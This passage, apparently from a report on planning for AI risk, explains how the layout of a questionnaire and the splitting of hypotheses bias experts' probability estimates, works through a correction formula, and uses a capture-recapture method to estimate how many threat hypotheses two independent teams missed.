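A group that took its hypotheses from the platforms would therefore have seen relatively little about whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or about the damage these systems might do. Some questions had several topic labels, so the percentages are shares of all labels, not of questions.

The comparison does not show that the platforms had overlooked either subject. They had 47 questions about alignment, and the interviews produced 25. The difference in emphasis also partly reflects who took part. The experts were all highly concerned about existential risk from AI, and people worried about alignment are likely to name events related to it. Experts on labour markets or nuclear strategy might have named other events, which is a good reason to interview them as well.

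Interviews are expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter ones that yield one or two questions each, and using language models or a paid crowd to generate more. A planning group needs even less precision at this stage, because it is only looking for a development that would change its plans. It can leave the exact definition until it decides to add the hypothesis.

### Several lists and several teams

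Since no list is neutral, a group can use more than one and see which results survive. In the AI example, combination 011 received 5% as one of eight options. Suppose other experts answer a yes-or-no question about the same combination and give it 14%. If both groups have the same beliefs and feel the same pull, the formula above gives two equations:

(1 − w) × belief + w/8 = 0.05

(1 − w) × belief + w/2 = 0.14

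Subtracting one from the other gives w = 0.24, which puts the belief at 2.6%, about half the figure from the original questionnaire. The correction depends heavily on its assumptions, and differences between two small groups of experts could easily be larger than the correction itself, so it is safer to use it as a warning. If the probability of an excluded combination changes severalfold when the layout of the questionnaire changes, the group should not write a scenario based on either figure.

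Splitting a hypothesis can also shift the results, even when it adds nothing new. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. A group that divides "misuse" into biological and digital attacks but leaves "loss of control" whole may therefore get a higher probability for misuse. Giving some experts a list that divides loss of control and leaves misuse whole would reveal this effect.

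None of these checks can reveal a threat that is missing from every version of the list. To look for such threats, the group could ask two teams to draw up lists without consulting each other. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hypotheses both teams missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one team lists 12 hypotheses, the other lists 10, and six appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's hypotheses. If its 10 hypotheses are also half of all those that exist, the total is 20. The two lists contain 16 different hypotheses, so about four are missing.

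The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hypothesis is equally easy to think of. Neither assumption is likely to be true of people who study AI risk, because they read many of the same papers and think of the same famous threats first. Both problems make the lists overlap more, which makes fewer hypotheses seem to be missing, so an estimate of four would probably be too low. Teams from different fields and countries would make the estimate more realistic, but they could still all overlook an unprecedented development.
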